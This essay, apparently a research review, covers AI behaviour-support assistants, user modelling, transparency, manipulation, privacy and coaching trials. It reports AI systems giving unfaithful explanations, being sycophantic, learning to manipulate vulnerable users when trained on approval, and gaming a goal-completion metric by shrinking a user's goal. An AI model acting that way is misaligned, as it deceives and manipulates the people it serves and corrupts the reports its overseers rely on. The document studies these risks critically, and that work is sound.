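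| Ask at every conflict | Asks whether he still wants to run | Conflicts are common, so he may tire of the questions |
| Words set the goal, actions shape the help | Keeps the goal and tries shorter runs or another time | It fails if the goal was never his |

The last rule seems the best place to start because it relies on John's own account for what he wants to become and on his log for which suggestions he will follow, and each source is the better guide for that purpose. It also lets the assistant handle ordinary lapses without questioning him about them.

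This approach needs a limit, though, or the assistant could spend years finding easier ways for John to do something he doesn't want to do. Weighing both what he says and what he does can supply that limit. If he keeps skipping a ten-minute run on free, dry evenings, the assistant has already removed most of the obstacles that could have excused him, and it should question whether he wants to run. It could then say that plenty of people give up running and ask what he would like to do instead, so that he can drop the goal without having to confess to anything.

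## Transparency, manipulation and privacy

If John's assistant weighs what he says against what he does, it may conclude that he no longer wants to run. He needs to be able to find this out and object before the assistant changes his plan. Chen and colleagues' third premise is that users find it hard to understand or adapt a system that has learned from behavioural data, and their fourth is that personalisation based on such data lends itself to manipulation. They expect conversation to help with both problems.

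### Seeing, understanding and changing

People use "transparency" for at least three abilities: seeing what an assistant has recorded about you, understanding why it gave a particular piece of advice, and changing the record or the advice. An assistant can offer one without the others. If it shows a user the entry "likes swimming", the user still can't tell whether that entry led to tonight's suggestion. If it has a button for fewer swimming suggestions, the user can change the advice without learning where it came from.

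How much John can see, understand and change depends mainly on how the assistant stores information about him. The table below compares the semantic user model with two other designs. A learned numerical profile is a list of numbers that a program has adjusted until they predict his behaviour well. A language model with written memory keeps sentences about him and reads them before it replies.

| Design | What John can see | Why it gave this advice | What he can change |
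| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic user model | Entries such as "rain makes running uncomfortable" | The software can list the entries and rules it used | One wrong link, which changes every suggestion that depends on it |
| Learned numerical profile | Numbers that usually have no plain meaning | Developers can estimate which data mattered most | Very little directly, though he can reset it or behave differently |
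| Language model with written memory | Sentences he can read | The model can write an explanation, which may be wrong | Any sentence, though the model may give the new one little weight |

The third premise is right about numerical profiles, but the important difference is how the assistant stores what it learns, not whether it learns from conversation or data. A developer could turn John's answers into a numerical profile that he can't read, or make inferences from records easy to inspect. In the system that Koo and colleagues built to infer values from old messages, users can click on any point in a chart to see the conversation behind it and the model's rating for each relevant value.

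Chen takes a similar view in her thesis, describing transparency as an act of communication that depends on how and in what context the system presents information. Conversation still has an advantage, because people already give their reasons in words they understand. That advantage lasts only if the assistant preserves those words or something close to them.

### Explanations that only sound right

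John can ask a language model why it suggested the pool, but the answer may not be the real reason. The model might reply that he had asked for more variety. It produces this reply as it produces any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. If John's request for variety is in its memory, "because you wanted more variety" is a likely answer whether or not the request affected the suggestion. The model may instead have picked the pool because it came first in a list of local facilities.

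Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as when people in the choice blindness experiments gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had rejected.

A common way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question and check whether the reasoning reveals the hint's influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that hints can change a model's answers even when its reasoning never mentions them. It suggests that a hint might act as a slight bias that builds up over many steps. If so, a user could read an explanation in which every sentence is reasonable and still not learn what swayed the decision.

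Researchers disagree about what such tests show. *Lie to Me* (2026) counts written reasoning as faithful only if it presents the hint as a reason for the answer. Mentioning the hint only to dismiss it or check it independently doesn't count. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no influence. Its experiments used small models, so the results may not apply to the larger ones that power many assistants.

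*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) expresses doubt that a model's explanations of itself reflect real introspection, but also describes existing tests of those explanations as unsuitable. One difficulty is that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tests whether a model's explanations help other language models predict what it will do. Explanations made the predictions 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. At that rate, an observer that predicted an assistant's choices correctly 70 times in 100 without explanations would be right about 80 times with them. So John can learn something from the assistant's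 explanations, but he shouldn't treat them as a record of how it reached its decision.

A more direct check is to change the supposed reason. If John deletes "wants more variety" from the assistant's memory and it suggests the pool just as often over several attempts, his wish for variety probably wasn't decisive. The developer could run this check automatically before showing John an explanation. With a semantic user model, the software can keep a list of the entries it used, which faithfully explains that step. But a language model could still introduce errors if it extracted those entries from John's remarks or put the explanation into words.

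### Showing a conversation to someone else

An assistant may also share what it learns with a lifestyle coach or doctor, who has to understand John from a conversation they weren't part of. Chen and two colleagues tested three ways of presenting such conversations to 94 people recruited through Prolific. The participants, most of whom were not coaches, read eight invented conversations in which someone explained to an assistant why they had missed a health goal. Each participant saw the conversations in one format:

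- the full text
- a list that sorted the person's statements under headings such as "mental state" and "work-related constraints"
- an interactive circle of icons, called the 360° tool, which showed the same statements when participants clicked on the icons

After each conversation, participants answered one multiple-choice question about the person's reasons and another about what that person would probably do in a similar situation. At the end, they rated how useful the format would be for advising a client. The first three rows below are simple averages of the results for short and long conversations.

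| Result | Full text | List | Interactive view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct about the reasons | 97% | 93% | 91% |
| Correct about what the person would do | 54% | 56% | 54% |
| Seconds taken to answer correctly about the reasons | 59 | 40 | 53 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.63 | 5.98 | 6.15 |

People who read the full text were significantly more accurate about the reasons than people who used either summary. Those who read the list were significantly faster. Participants rated the interactive view significantly more useful than the full text, even though its users made the most mistakes. Participants who said they knew more about healthy living tended to make more mistakes and to rate the formats as more useful. A display can therefore make people feel well informed without improving their understanding.

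When participants could choose between their own format and the full text, 62.5% of those with the list preferred the full text, but 61% of those with the interactive view preferred the interactive view. People who wanted the full text said it preserved context and intent.

For behaviour support, the question about future behaviour has a weakness, because readers can answer it correctly by predicting another lapse. In the sample question, a client who wants to exercise comes home late and exhausted, and the correct answer is that they will collapse on the couch and watch television. Neither comprehension question tested whether readers understood what the client wanted to become.

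The thesis also reports that longer conversations led to better predictions, but its figures conflict. The percentages favour the long conversations, while the counts of correct answers favour the short ones, 223 to 176. The labels in one of the tables seem to be switched, so it is unclear which length helped.

Nobody in the experiment looked at information about themselves, so it can't show whether John would spot a mistake in his own user model. The third premise most needs evidence on this point. Chen suggests showing users their own data as a further step, because it might improve privacy and trust.

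### What a health app is trying to optimise

The fourth premise comes from *Optimization of what?* (Sax, 2021), a philosophical analysis of popular for-profit health apps. These apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising, in-app purchases or users' data, all of which bring in more when more people use the app. Sax argues that developers therefore optimise for engagement first, even when they promise to improve users' health. They can run constant experiments to find out what brings people back. Sax describes a Google tool that let developers track 500 kinds of event inside an app.

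One of Sax's examples is the meditation app Headspace, which looks simple and calm. In 2018, the company advertised for an analyst to find the "key levers for new user growth, retention, and revenue". Sax acknowledges that a job advertisement doesn't prove how the company operates. He also describes how apps stretch the idea of health to cover almost anything they might promote. The blog of MyFitnessPal, a calorie counter, presented headphones and alarm clocks as relevant to a healthy life.

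Sax places manipulation between rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and coercion, which leaves someone no reasonable alternative. An influence has to meet four conditions to count as manipulation:

1. It is intentional.
2. It serves the manipulator's ends and takes the other person's interests into account only where that is useful.
3. It targets something exploitable about the person, such as an insecurity.
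4. The manipulator doesn't announce it.

Ordinary businesses often meet the first two conditions, so an app isn't manipulative merely because it makes money. An app that meets the second condition may still benefit its users. If fitter customers renew their subscriptions more often, the company has a reason to make John fitter, but only while doing so is profitable.

Sax argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden from its target, though other philosophers hold that it does. He imagines a former employee of Headspace's data science department who knows exactly how the app finds and uses people's insecurities but can still be influenced by it. If Sax is right, an assistant could show John its whole model of him, explain every suggestion honestly and still manipulate him. Transparency would make the manipulation easier to notice, but wouldn't prevent it.

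Sax's argument also supports conversation less than the fourth premise suggests. Chen and colleagues expect open conversation to reduce the risk, but an assistant can ask an open question and covertly use the answer. Suppose John says that he feels guilty after missing a run. The assistant could word its next message more gently, or wait until he misses another run and then advertise a premium coaching plan. Sax stresses that empowering people and manipulating them require much the same information, which an alignment dialogue is designed to collect.

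The danger therefore comes from what the developer rewards, whatever the source of the information. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for when agents appear understanding in order to deceive or misdirect people. An assistant that knows why John runs could seem far more understanding than one that knows only his step count. Sax (2021), in *Between Empowerment and Manipulation*, argues that European law on unfair commercial practices has an important role in dealing with manipulation by health apps.

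### Conversation as a means of influence

An assistant that talks to John can change his mind even without a hidden motive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. The AI systems moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

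The advantage seems to come from how much information the systems could supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to messages of human length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy mattered less than quantity, and people could barely tell when a partner was making more false claims. A behaviour-support assistant that sends John short messages would lose this advantage, but it could still be as persuasive as a trained debater.

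Another experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Participants also rated the AI system higher for helping them form specific plans to act. Behaviour-support assistants use that technique too, which illustrates Sax's point that support and manipulation can look alike.

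These results don't show that an assistant could easily change John's deeper values. The systems had instructions to persuade, and the topics were public policy and a small donation. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up 5 to 10 months later, the average shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. But John would talk to his assistant every week, so it could influence him again before the effect wore off.

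Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, open questions or their partner's values were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts, which is mildly reassuring for alignment dialogues. Information about John's values may therefore give an assistant less power over his opinions than a steady supply of arguments would. The persuaders were talking to strangers, though, and an assistant he has used for a year may be able to persuade him more effectively with what he has told it.

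### Telling users what they want to hear

An assistant can also do harm through sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so training on people's ratings can encourage it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

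John gives his short-term feedback at six o'clock. If he says that he deserves a rest, he will probably give a higher rating to an assistant that agrees. That assistant would seem supportive every evening while helping him abandon the plan he made on Sunday. Sycophancy can also affect explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* lists it as one reason a model may give a coherent but misleading account of its decision. If John suggests that the assistant dropped his runs because of the weather, it may agree whether or not that was the reason.

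### Changing the user to fit the support

A more serious problem arises if the assistant can score well by changing what John wants. Suppose he plans three runs a week and completes one, and the developer rewards the assistant for the share of planned runs he completes. The assistant could raise its score from 33% to 100% by helping him run three times, or by persuading him to plan only one run. Persuading him is easier, but he would run no more than before.

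Chen and colleagues' definition of alignment has the same weakness, because an assistant can match its support to what the user wants either by improving the support or by changing what the user wants. Asking John whether he is satisfied wouldn't show which had happened, because he might be satisfied with his new, smaller goal.

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on simulated users' approval and found that the models learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it. This happened even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, and the models treated the others normally. A high average satisfaction score could therefore hide harm to a small group. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products.

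An assistant may also shift someone's values without being rewarded for it, as when one of Yun's participants changed his mind about national security. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found no such shift after five-minute conversations with GPT-4, but the model's only task was to learn what people valued.

A partial safeguard is to keep a dated copy of each goal and record who proposed any change. If John cuts his plan to one run because he has taken up swimming, the assistant can adopt the new goal. But if the assistant keeps suggesting smaller goals and John keeps agreeing, the developer should treat his agreement as weaker evidence of what he wants and also measure progress against the original plan.

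### When the user has asked to change

A behaviour-support assistant need not avoid influencing its user. John installed his because he wanted to behave differently, so an assistant that didn't change his behaviour would have failed. He may even want pressure. Suppose he says on Sunday, "If I try to skip, remind me that I promised my partner." When the assistant reminds him on Tuesday, it makes him feel guilty, but he chose this method for his own purpose.

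The same reminder could be manipulative if the assistant had found out about the promise from John's messages and discovered by experiment that guilt kept him using the app. Whether it is manipulative depends on whose purpose it serves and whether John agreed to that kind of influence. A general request such as "help me get fit" shouldn't count as permission to use every weakness the assistant can find.

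He must also be able to withdraw his permission. This is difficult because at six o'clock he may want to withdraw it for the same reason he gave it. One solution is to let him skip any run immediately but wait until the next morning before changing his long-term goal. That protects his Sunday plan from a passing mood without letting the assistant hold him to it indefinitely.

John's later approval isn't enough to rule out manipulation, because if the assistant has changed what he wants, that change may be why he approves. Successful manipulation could therefore pass the test in *Constructive Alignment*, which relies on a person's final preferences. It also helps to ask whether he would have agreed to the method beforehand, had he known what it was and who would profit.

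The difference between a supportive assistant and one designed to maximise engagement is clearest when John's interests conflict with the company's. Suppose he now runs three times a week without any help. A supportive assistant would send fewer messages and might suggest that he no longer needs it. One designed to maximise engagement might suggest a new problem for him to work on. Developers could show which kind they had built by reporting how many users reach their goals and stop using the assistant.

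A user's consent has limits even when the goal is their own. Chen discusses people who ask for help with dangerous amounts of exercise or with skipping medication against medical advice, and suggests that the assistant might refuse, redirect them gently or refer them to a human expert. But she warns against treating all resistance as a failure. Someone may reject a weight-loss goal because they find it psychologically harmful. In that case, she argues, supporting them may mean helping them defend their position against the standard advice.

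### What tracking reveals and what people say

Tracking and conversation threaten privacy in different ways. A phone that records John's movements, sleep and heart rate collects far more data than he would ever type, and it keeps collecting even when he has forgotten about it. In conversation he can decide what to leave out. Chen and colleagues therefore hope that dialogue can balance what the assistant asks against what the user is willing to tell.

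But reasons can be more sensitive than the behaviour they explain. A step count shows that John stayed at home. If the assistant asks why, he may say that he has started drinking again, or that he is afraid of having a heart attack like his father. If the wrong people saw it, a single answer like this could harm him more than a year of step counts.

People may volunteer such things without being asked directly. In the casual chats that Yun and colleagues studied, participants discussed an average of 110 topics, and the paper's examples include substance use and personal fears. They also cite research on ways to encourage this openness, such as using people's names, making small talk and giving the chatbot a personality. John is free to decide what he discloses, but a designer can influence his decisions.

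He may also reveal more than he intends. Yun and colleagues cite work showing that language models can infer sensitive personal attributes from ordinary text almost as well as people can, at a fraction of the cost. His explanations also often involve other people. If he tells the assistant he missed a run because his partner was depressed, it stores information about his partner, who never agreed to use the assistant.

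If the assistant uses both conversation and behavioural data, it can intrude on John's privacy in two ways. Location data might show that he spent Tuesday evening in a bar, and his answer to a question about that evening might reveal why.

### Who gets to read the answers

A patient may feel differently about something he told an assistant once his doctor has it. Chen showed five healthcare experts a scenario in which a patient tells an assistant that he stopped exercising because his family was visiting. The assistant later sees a grandson's birthday in the patient's calendar and tells a member of his doctor's staff how important family is to him. This could lead to better advice about the birthday party. But he was only explaining a few missed workouts, and might not expect his answer to reach the clinic.

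The experts had significant concerns about what the assistant would share. They wanted it to tell patients why it collects information, how it will use it and how this helps their treatment. They also thought that family doctors, who have little time, should get only what affects medical decisions. A short summary would save the doctor time and help protect the patient's privacy. The drawback is that Chen's readers understood people's reasons best from the full conversation, which also reveals the most about them.

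Koo and colleagues took unusual care with the private messages in their study. Their software read the exported chat files in the participant's browser and uploaded messages only after the participant had seen a preview and agreed. It also replaced the senders' names. The researchers ran the language model on servers they controlled instead of sending the text to a commercial provider, and they deleted the messages after the model had rated them. However, the messages could still mention people by name, and they included what the participants' friends and relatives had written.

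Deleting the original conversations protects privacy but makes inferences drawn from them harder to check. If John's assistant keeps only "values achievement: 4.6", he can't look up the remark that led to it. The assistant could store the conversations on his phone and send only its conclusions to the company's servers, so he could still inspect the evidence.

Controls over memory also have to cover everything the assistant uses. In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on users' past conversations as well as on a separate list of saved memories. Someone who checks only the list may therefore miss information that still affects the replies. Deleting an entry may also leave in place conclusions the assistant has drawn from it. Suppose John removes his remark about drinking, but the assistant has already concluded that it should keep him away from evening events. Unless it recorded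 the source of that conclusion, it will keep steering him away from his running club's Friday dinners, and he won't know why.

A semantic user model can link each conclusion to the statements behind it, so that deleting a statement also removes or flags any conclusions that depended on it. Before storing a sensitive answer, the assistant could also ask John how he wants it used. He might let the assistant use his remark about drinking to plan this week, but not keep the remark for next month or pass it on to his doctor.

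## Trials of coaching systems: effects on behaviour

People may put up with tracking or personal questions if an assistant helps them change, but knowing a user's values doesn't guarantee that it will. An assistant could describe exactly why John wants to exercise, and he might still not do it. Another could get him walking every day without knowing his reasons. To find out what helps, researchers have to measure what people do.

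### HeartSteps and the effect of a suggestion

An adaptive intervention automatically changes the timing or content of its support according to the user's state and past responses. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, is an early example. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2018) tested the app's suggestions on 44 adults over six weeks.

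This was a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each person repeatedly instead of keeping them in one group throughout, as most trials do. Five times a day, at times the user had chosen, the app selected at random whether to send a suggestion, and whether to suggest walking or just sitting less. That makes up to 210 decisions per person over six weeks. The researchers compared the steps people took in the 30 minutes after each decision, with and without a suggestion.

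An ordinary log can't show whether prompts make someone walk more. John may walk more after lunchtime prompts, but perhaps he walks at lunchtime anyway. If the system decides at random whether to prompt him, his usual habits affect the times with and without a prompt equally.

| Extra steps in 30 minutes, compared with no suggestion | Average over six weeks | At the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any suggestion | 35 (14%) | 167 (66%) |
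| Walking suggestion | 59 (24%) | 271 (107%) |

The average effect of any suggestion was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Walking suggestions had a significant effect, but suggestions to sit less had no detectable effect. At 100 steps a minute, 271 steps take less than three minutes and 59 steps take about half a minute, so the effect was small even before it declined. The trial measured steps only in the half hour after each suggestion. If a prompt at noon leads John to take a walk he would otherwise have taken at one, it counts as a success even though he has walked no further that day.

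### Thompson sampling step by step

The app in that trial chose at random and didn't learn. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that learns when a suggestion is likely to help. It was designed for a 90-day trial with people with slightly high blood pressure.

The program uses reinforcement learning. Its state describes the user's situation, including location, temperature, recent steps and recent suggestions. Its two actions are sending a suggestion and doing nothing. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the user takes in the next 30 minutes. Going from 100 steps to 200 therefore counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a few long walks don't dominate the results.

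If the program always does what has worked best so far, it may never discover something better, but if it keeps experimenting, it sends many useless prompts. Thompson sampling balances these two risks. The program keeps a range of estimates of how well an action works, picks one at random, favouring the more plausible ones, and acts as if it were true. When there is little data, the estimates vary widely, so the program tries both actions. As evidence builds up, it settles on the better one.

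HeartSteps applies the method five times a day:

1. It checks whether the user can receive a suggestion. If the sensors indicate that John may be driving, it sends nothing.
2. It looks up the features that may change how well a suggestion works. These are his location, how much he uses the app, how much his steps at this time of day varied over the past week, and how many suggestions he has had lately.
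3. It works out its current belief about the effect of a suggestion in this situation. The belief is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s.
4. It calculates the probability that the effect is greater than η, the estimated cost of adding to the user's burden.
5. It moves this probability to 0.1 if it is lower and to 0.8 if it is higher, then makes a random choice with that probability of sending.
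6. It records John's steps over the next 30 minutes. At night, it uses the day's results to update its beliefs.

The numbers below are invented to show how the rule behaves. An effect of 0.10 on the logarithmic scale means about 10% more steps.

| Situation | Mean effect m | Standard deviation s | Burden η | Chance that effect exceeds η | Probability of sending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
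| First days, few suggestions | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First days, many suggestions | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Later, suggestions seem to work | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Later, suggestions seem useless | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The nightly update combines the program's previous estimate of the effect with the new data. Suppose the previous estimate is the one in the first row, and John's first week alone gives an estimate of −0.10 with the same standard deviation of 0.20. The two estimates are equally precise, so the new mean is halfway between them, at 0, and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.14. With η still at 0.05, the probability of sending falls from 0.60 to 0.36.

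Liao and colleagues based the starting beliefs on data from 37 participants in the earlier study. Without these beliefs, the program would have to learn everything from each new user, who might lose interest before it had learned much. They also designed the calculation so that a poor forecast of how much someone would walk without a suggestion doesn't distort the estimate of the suggestion's effect.

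The burden term accounts for the harm a suggestion can do later, even if it helps now. The program keeps a score of recent suggestions. At each decision time, it multiplies the score by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent a suggestion since the previous decision time. If John got a suggestion every time, his score would approach 20. If the suggestions stopped, the score would halve in just under three days. The program uses this score to estimate how much another suggestion now would reduce the benefit of later ones. A program that counted only a suggestion's effect on the next half hour would tend to send too many.

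The limits of 0.1 and 0.8 keep the program experimenting, in case John's responses change. They also let researchers estimate afterwards what would have happened under a different rule.

### A goal chosen in advance

HeartSteps learns which support works for a goal that someone has already set. It doesn't infer John's values, so Chen and colleagues' first premise doesn't count against it as it does against reward inference. A log can't show behaviour that hasn't happened yet, but HeartSteps can create some of the missing evidence by trying a suggestion and recording what follows. It only has to measure whether John walks more when it sends a message, so it doesn't need to classify a skipped walk as a lapse or a considered choice.

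The same problem arises when designers choose the reward a system learns from. HeartSteps uses step counts, which suit a person who wants to walk more. If a user has switched to swimming, the app will keep learning how to make him walk. If a prompt at six o'clock leads him to go swimming without his tracker, the app will record almost no steps and learn that prompts at six don't work. More data of the same kind would only reinforce this error.

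A program can choose a user's targets without knowing what the user values. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier study in which software used people's past step counts to set their daily step goals for the coming week. The study's researchers had decided that more steps were better.

Users can supply part of the goal. In the year-long HeartSteps II study described in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, participants use the app to plan how they will be active and to set activity goals, while the app randomises its suggestions. This is close to letting users' words set the goal and their behaviour shape the help. It works only as far as the reward matches the goal. A half-hour step count, for example, is a poor measure of a plan to swim twice a week.

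A later HeartSteps trial, listed by TrialX, involves 60 people who are finishing or have recently finished cardiac rehabilitation. Some of the app's suggestions aim to trigger positive feelings that people will come to associate with being active. This could be very helpful for a heart patient who wants to exercise but dreads it. Because the app tries to change how people feel about an activity, it is also more important that they have chosen the activity themselves.

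### An AI programme against human coaches

The effect of a prompt on the next half hour is weak evidence of its effect on people's health a year later. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, 2025) reports a 12-month trial of 368 overweight or obese adults with prediabetes, meaning that their blood sugar was above normal but not high enough for a diagnosis of diabetes. The researchers referred 183 of them to an automated programme and 185 to a programme led remotely by human coaches.

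The automated programme described in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) consisted of an app called Sweetch and a digital scale. The app passively collected data on steps, sleep, location, calendar entries and app use. Users weighed themselves and could log meals, medication and any activity the phone had missed. The software used these data to infer the user's likely obstacles and chose a message to address them. A full calendar, for example, suggested that the user lacked the opportunity to exercise. A reinforcement learning program then checked whether the message had led to action and adjusted later messages. Users could turn notifications on or off but couldn't choose when or how often they came.

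The app tests its guess about the obstacle by seeing whether the user responds to the message, rather than by asking the user, as it would in an alignment dialogue.

To count as a success, participants had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, below 6.5% throughout. They also had to do at least one of the following by the end of the year:

- lose at least 5% of their weight
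- lose at least 4% of their weight and be active for at least 150 minutes a week
- lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points

The trial tested whether the automated programme was "non-inferior" to the human-led one, meaning not worse by more than a preset margin of 15 percentage points. The success rates were 31.7% for the automated programme and 31.9% for the human-led one. The confidence interval included differences of up to 8.2 points in favour of the human-led programme. This was within the margin, so the automated programme met the criterion for non-inferiority.

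The 15-point margin is generous. If the human-led programme's true success rate is 32%, an automated one with a rate of only 18% would fall within it. The actual result was much better than the margin required, but the automated programme could still be several points less effective.

*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (2026), a systematic review, gives the separate results.

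| Result | Automated | Human-led |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Lost at least 5% of weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and were active for 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points (130 people per group) | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Median weekly activity at 12 months | 211 minutes | 174 minutes |

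The main result included everyone referred to a programme, whether or not they started. This is a sensible way to assess the effect of a doctor's referral, but it mixes how well a programme works with how easy it is to begin. The automated programme may have made up for weaker coaching by getting more people to start.

The difference in activity doesn't show that the app made people more active. Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) analysed 151 people from the automated group in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, and their median activity at the start was already 250 minutes a week. The figure of 211 minutes covers a slightly different set of people, so comparing the two doesn't prove a decline, but it gives no sign of an increase. Many participants had passed the 150-minute threshold before they opened the app.

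The trial had no group without a programme, so it can't show how many people would have succeeded anyway. Results from Alive-PD, another automated programme, give some idea. According to *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* (2026), Alive-PD used people's reports of their own behaviour to set weekly goals for diet, activity and weight, gave feedback and suggested solutions to problems. In a six-month randomised trial, HbA1c fell by an average of 0.26 points with Alive-PD and 0.18 points with usual care. The difference was statistically significant, but the average drop with usual care was still close to 0.2 points. Some of the people who met the HbA1c target in the Sweetch trial would probably have met it without either programme.

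Alive-PD also shows that an automated programme can help people using what they tell it. But participants reported what they had done, not what they valued, and their accounts may have been too favourable.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) describes the two programmes as reducing the risk of diabetes to a similar extent. In the trial, similar shares of people in each programme reached benchmarks associated with lower risk. A one-year trial of this size can't show how many participants will develop diabetes later.

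### What the adaptive messages contributed

Even if Sweetch works, the trial can't show that its learning algorithm was responsible, because the app also offered a scale, charts, lessons, challenges and a leaderboard. When Lalani and colleagues surveyed 128 participants at the end of the year, half agreed that the scale had helped them achieve their goals, and slightly under half said the same of weight and activity tracking. Only 29% agreed that the notifications, which were the AI's main product, had helped. People may not notice what influences them, but the researchers reasonably conclude that it is uncertain how much the personalisation contributed.

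App use also fell over the year. The median participant opened the app on 98 of about 330 days. Those who used it most had 2.6 times the odds of success of those who used it least, but motivated people may use such apps more, or losing weight may have encouraged participants to keep using it. Heavy users were no more likely to reach the activity target.

To isolate the algorithm's effect, the researchers would have needed a third group whose app sent just as many messages without adapting them. If that group had done equally well, John could get the same benefit from a scale and a few reminders without letting an app read his calendar.

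EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* reports that, in a follow-up study, human coaching scored higher than the automated programme in every part of a 30-item survey of acceptability. At 12 months, 46.5% of the automated group would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human-led group would have preferred the automated programme. The automated programme didn't converse with users, which may partly explain its lower scores. But human coaching took place in groups, and participants may have valued one another's company more than a chance to talk about their own goals, so the result doesn't show that people would have preferred a chatbot to the automated programme.

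### Adding conversation to activity data

A language model can combine what users say with what their trackers record. Jörke, Vainio and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GPTCoach* with the Stanford chatbot on which Bloom was later based. The chatbot asks about the user's circumstances and aims, can look up their tracker data, and finishes with a plan.

Before building their coaching system, the researchers interviewed 12 health professionals and 10 people who might want coaching. They also cite research which found that coaches have to interpret tracking data with the client because they can't read the client's needs from the data alone.

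In a lab study, 16 people each had one conversation with GPTCoach, a chatbot meant to combine what they said with three months of their data. Trained coders judged that 93% of its conversational behaviours were either consistent with motivational interviewing or neutral. It used the data less reliably, sometimes bringing them in to support a conversation about change and sometimes giving advice without them. The study covered only one session, so it couldn't test whether anyone became more active.

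*Bloom* reports a four-week randomised trial of the later app. Its coach, Beebo, starts by asking about the user's motivations, long-term goals, past experience, obstacles and preferences. The user and Beebo then agree on a weekly plan. An Apple Watch records activity, and the app marks planned workouts as complete. At the weekly check-in, Beebo discusses the user's own assessment of the week, the watch data and the completed plan, then proposes changes. It also keeps summaries of earlier conversations.

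If John planned three runs and completed one, Beebo would ask about his motivation and what got in the way, and might suggest a simpler activity or another time. If he completed all three but was still below the recommended amount of exercise, Beebo would discuss doing a little more. So the user shapes much of the plan in Bloom, but public health guidelines also influence it.

Beebo is also designed to avoid endorsing a user's motive if the user seems driven by guilt or a lack of self-worth, and it may try to present that motive in a more positive light. This seems wise for someone who exercises out of self-hatred. But it means Beebo doesn't always accept the reasons users give, and it could misjudge a person whose guilt reflects a promise they care about.

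### What the Bloom trial compared

The trial included 54 people who owned an Apple Watch, wanted to be more active and were not already very active. The researchers randomly assigned 26 to the full app and 28 to a version without a language model. Both versions had activity tracking, weekly plans, notifications and a garden on the phone screen that grew as users completed their plans.

People in the comparison group answered the same reflective questions that the designers had given Beebo, but they typed their answers into a form and the app didn't use them. This helps in judging Chen's argument, because both groups could benefit if thinking about their goals helped by itself, but only the full app could use the answers to choose support. In the full app, Beebo also held conversations, wrote the notifications, helped make the plans and commented on the watch data, so the trial can't isolate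 the value of what Beebo learned about its users.

Both groups became significantly more active than in the three months before the study. The number of people who met the guideline of 150 minutes a week doubled. But the full app showed no clear advantage in steps, distance, energy use or exercise minutes.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect of conversation on behaviour. Detecting the small differences typical of such apps would have taken hundreds of people. The increase in both groups is also hard to attribute to the apps, because participants had volunteered to become more active, knew that researchers were monitoring them, and received between $126 and $250. Better weather may also have helped, since the study took place in May and June.

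The clearest differences were in attitudes. People who used the full app reported a stronger belief that their activity was good for them. They also said they enjoyed exercise more, counted more kinds of movement as exercise and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. Their plans were more varied, and they completed slightly more of what they had planned.

Those changes could affect behaviour later. Someone who forgives himself for a missed run may find it easier to go on the next one, but the study ended after four weeks, so this remains a hypothesis. The researchers ran no significance tests on the survey results because they had measured many things without strong predictions. Beebo was also instructed to praise progress, so users who reported greater confidence in the benefits of their activity may partly have been repeating what it had told them.

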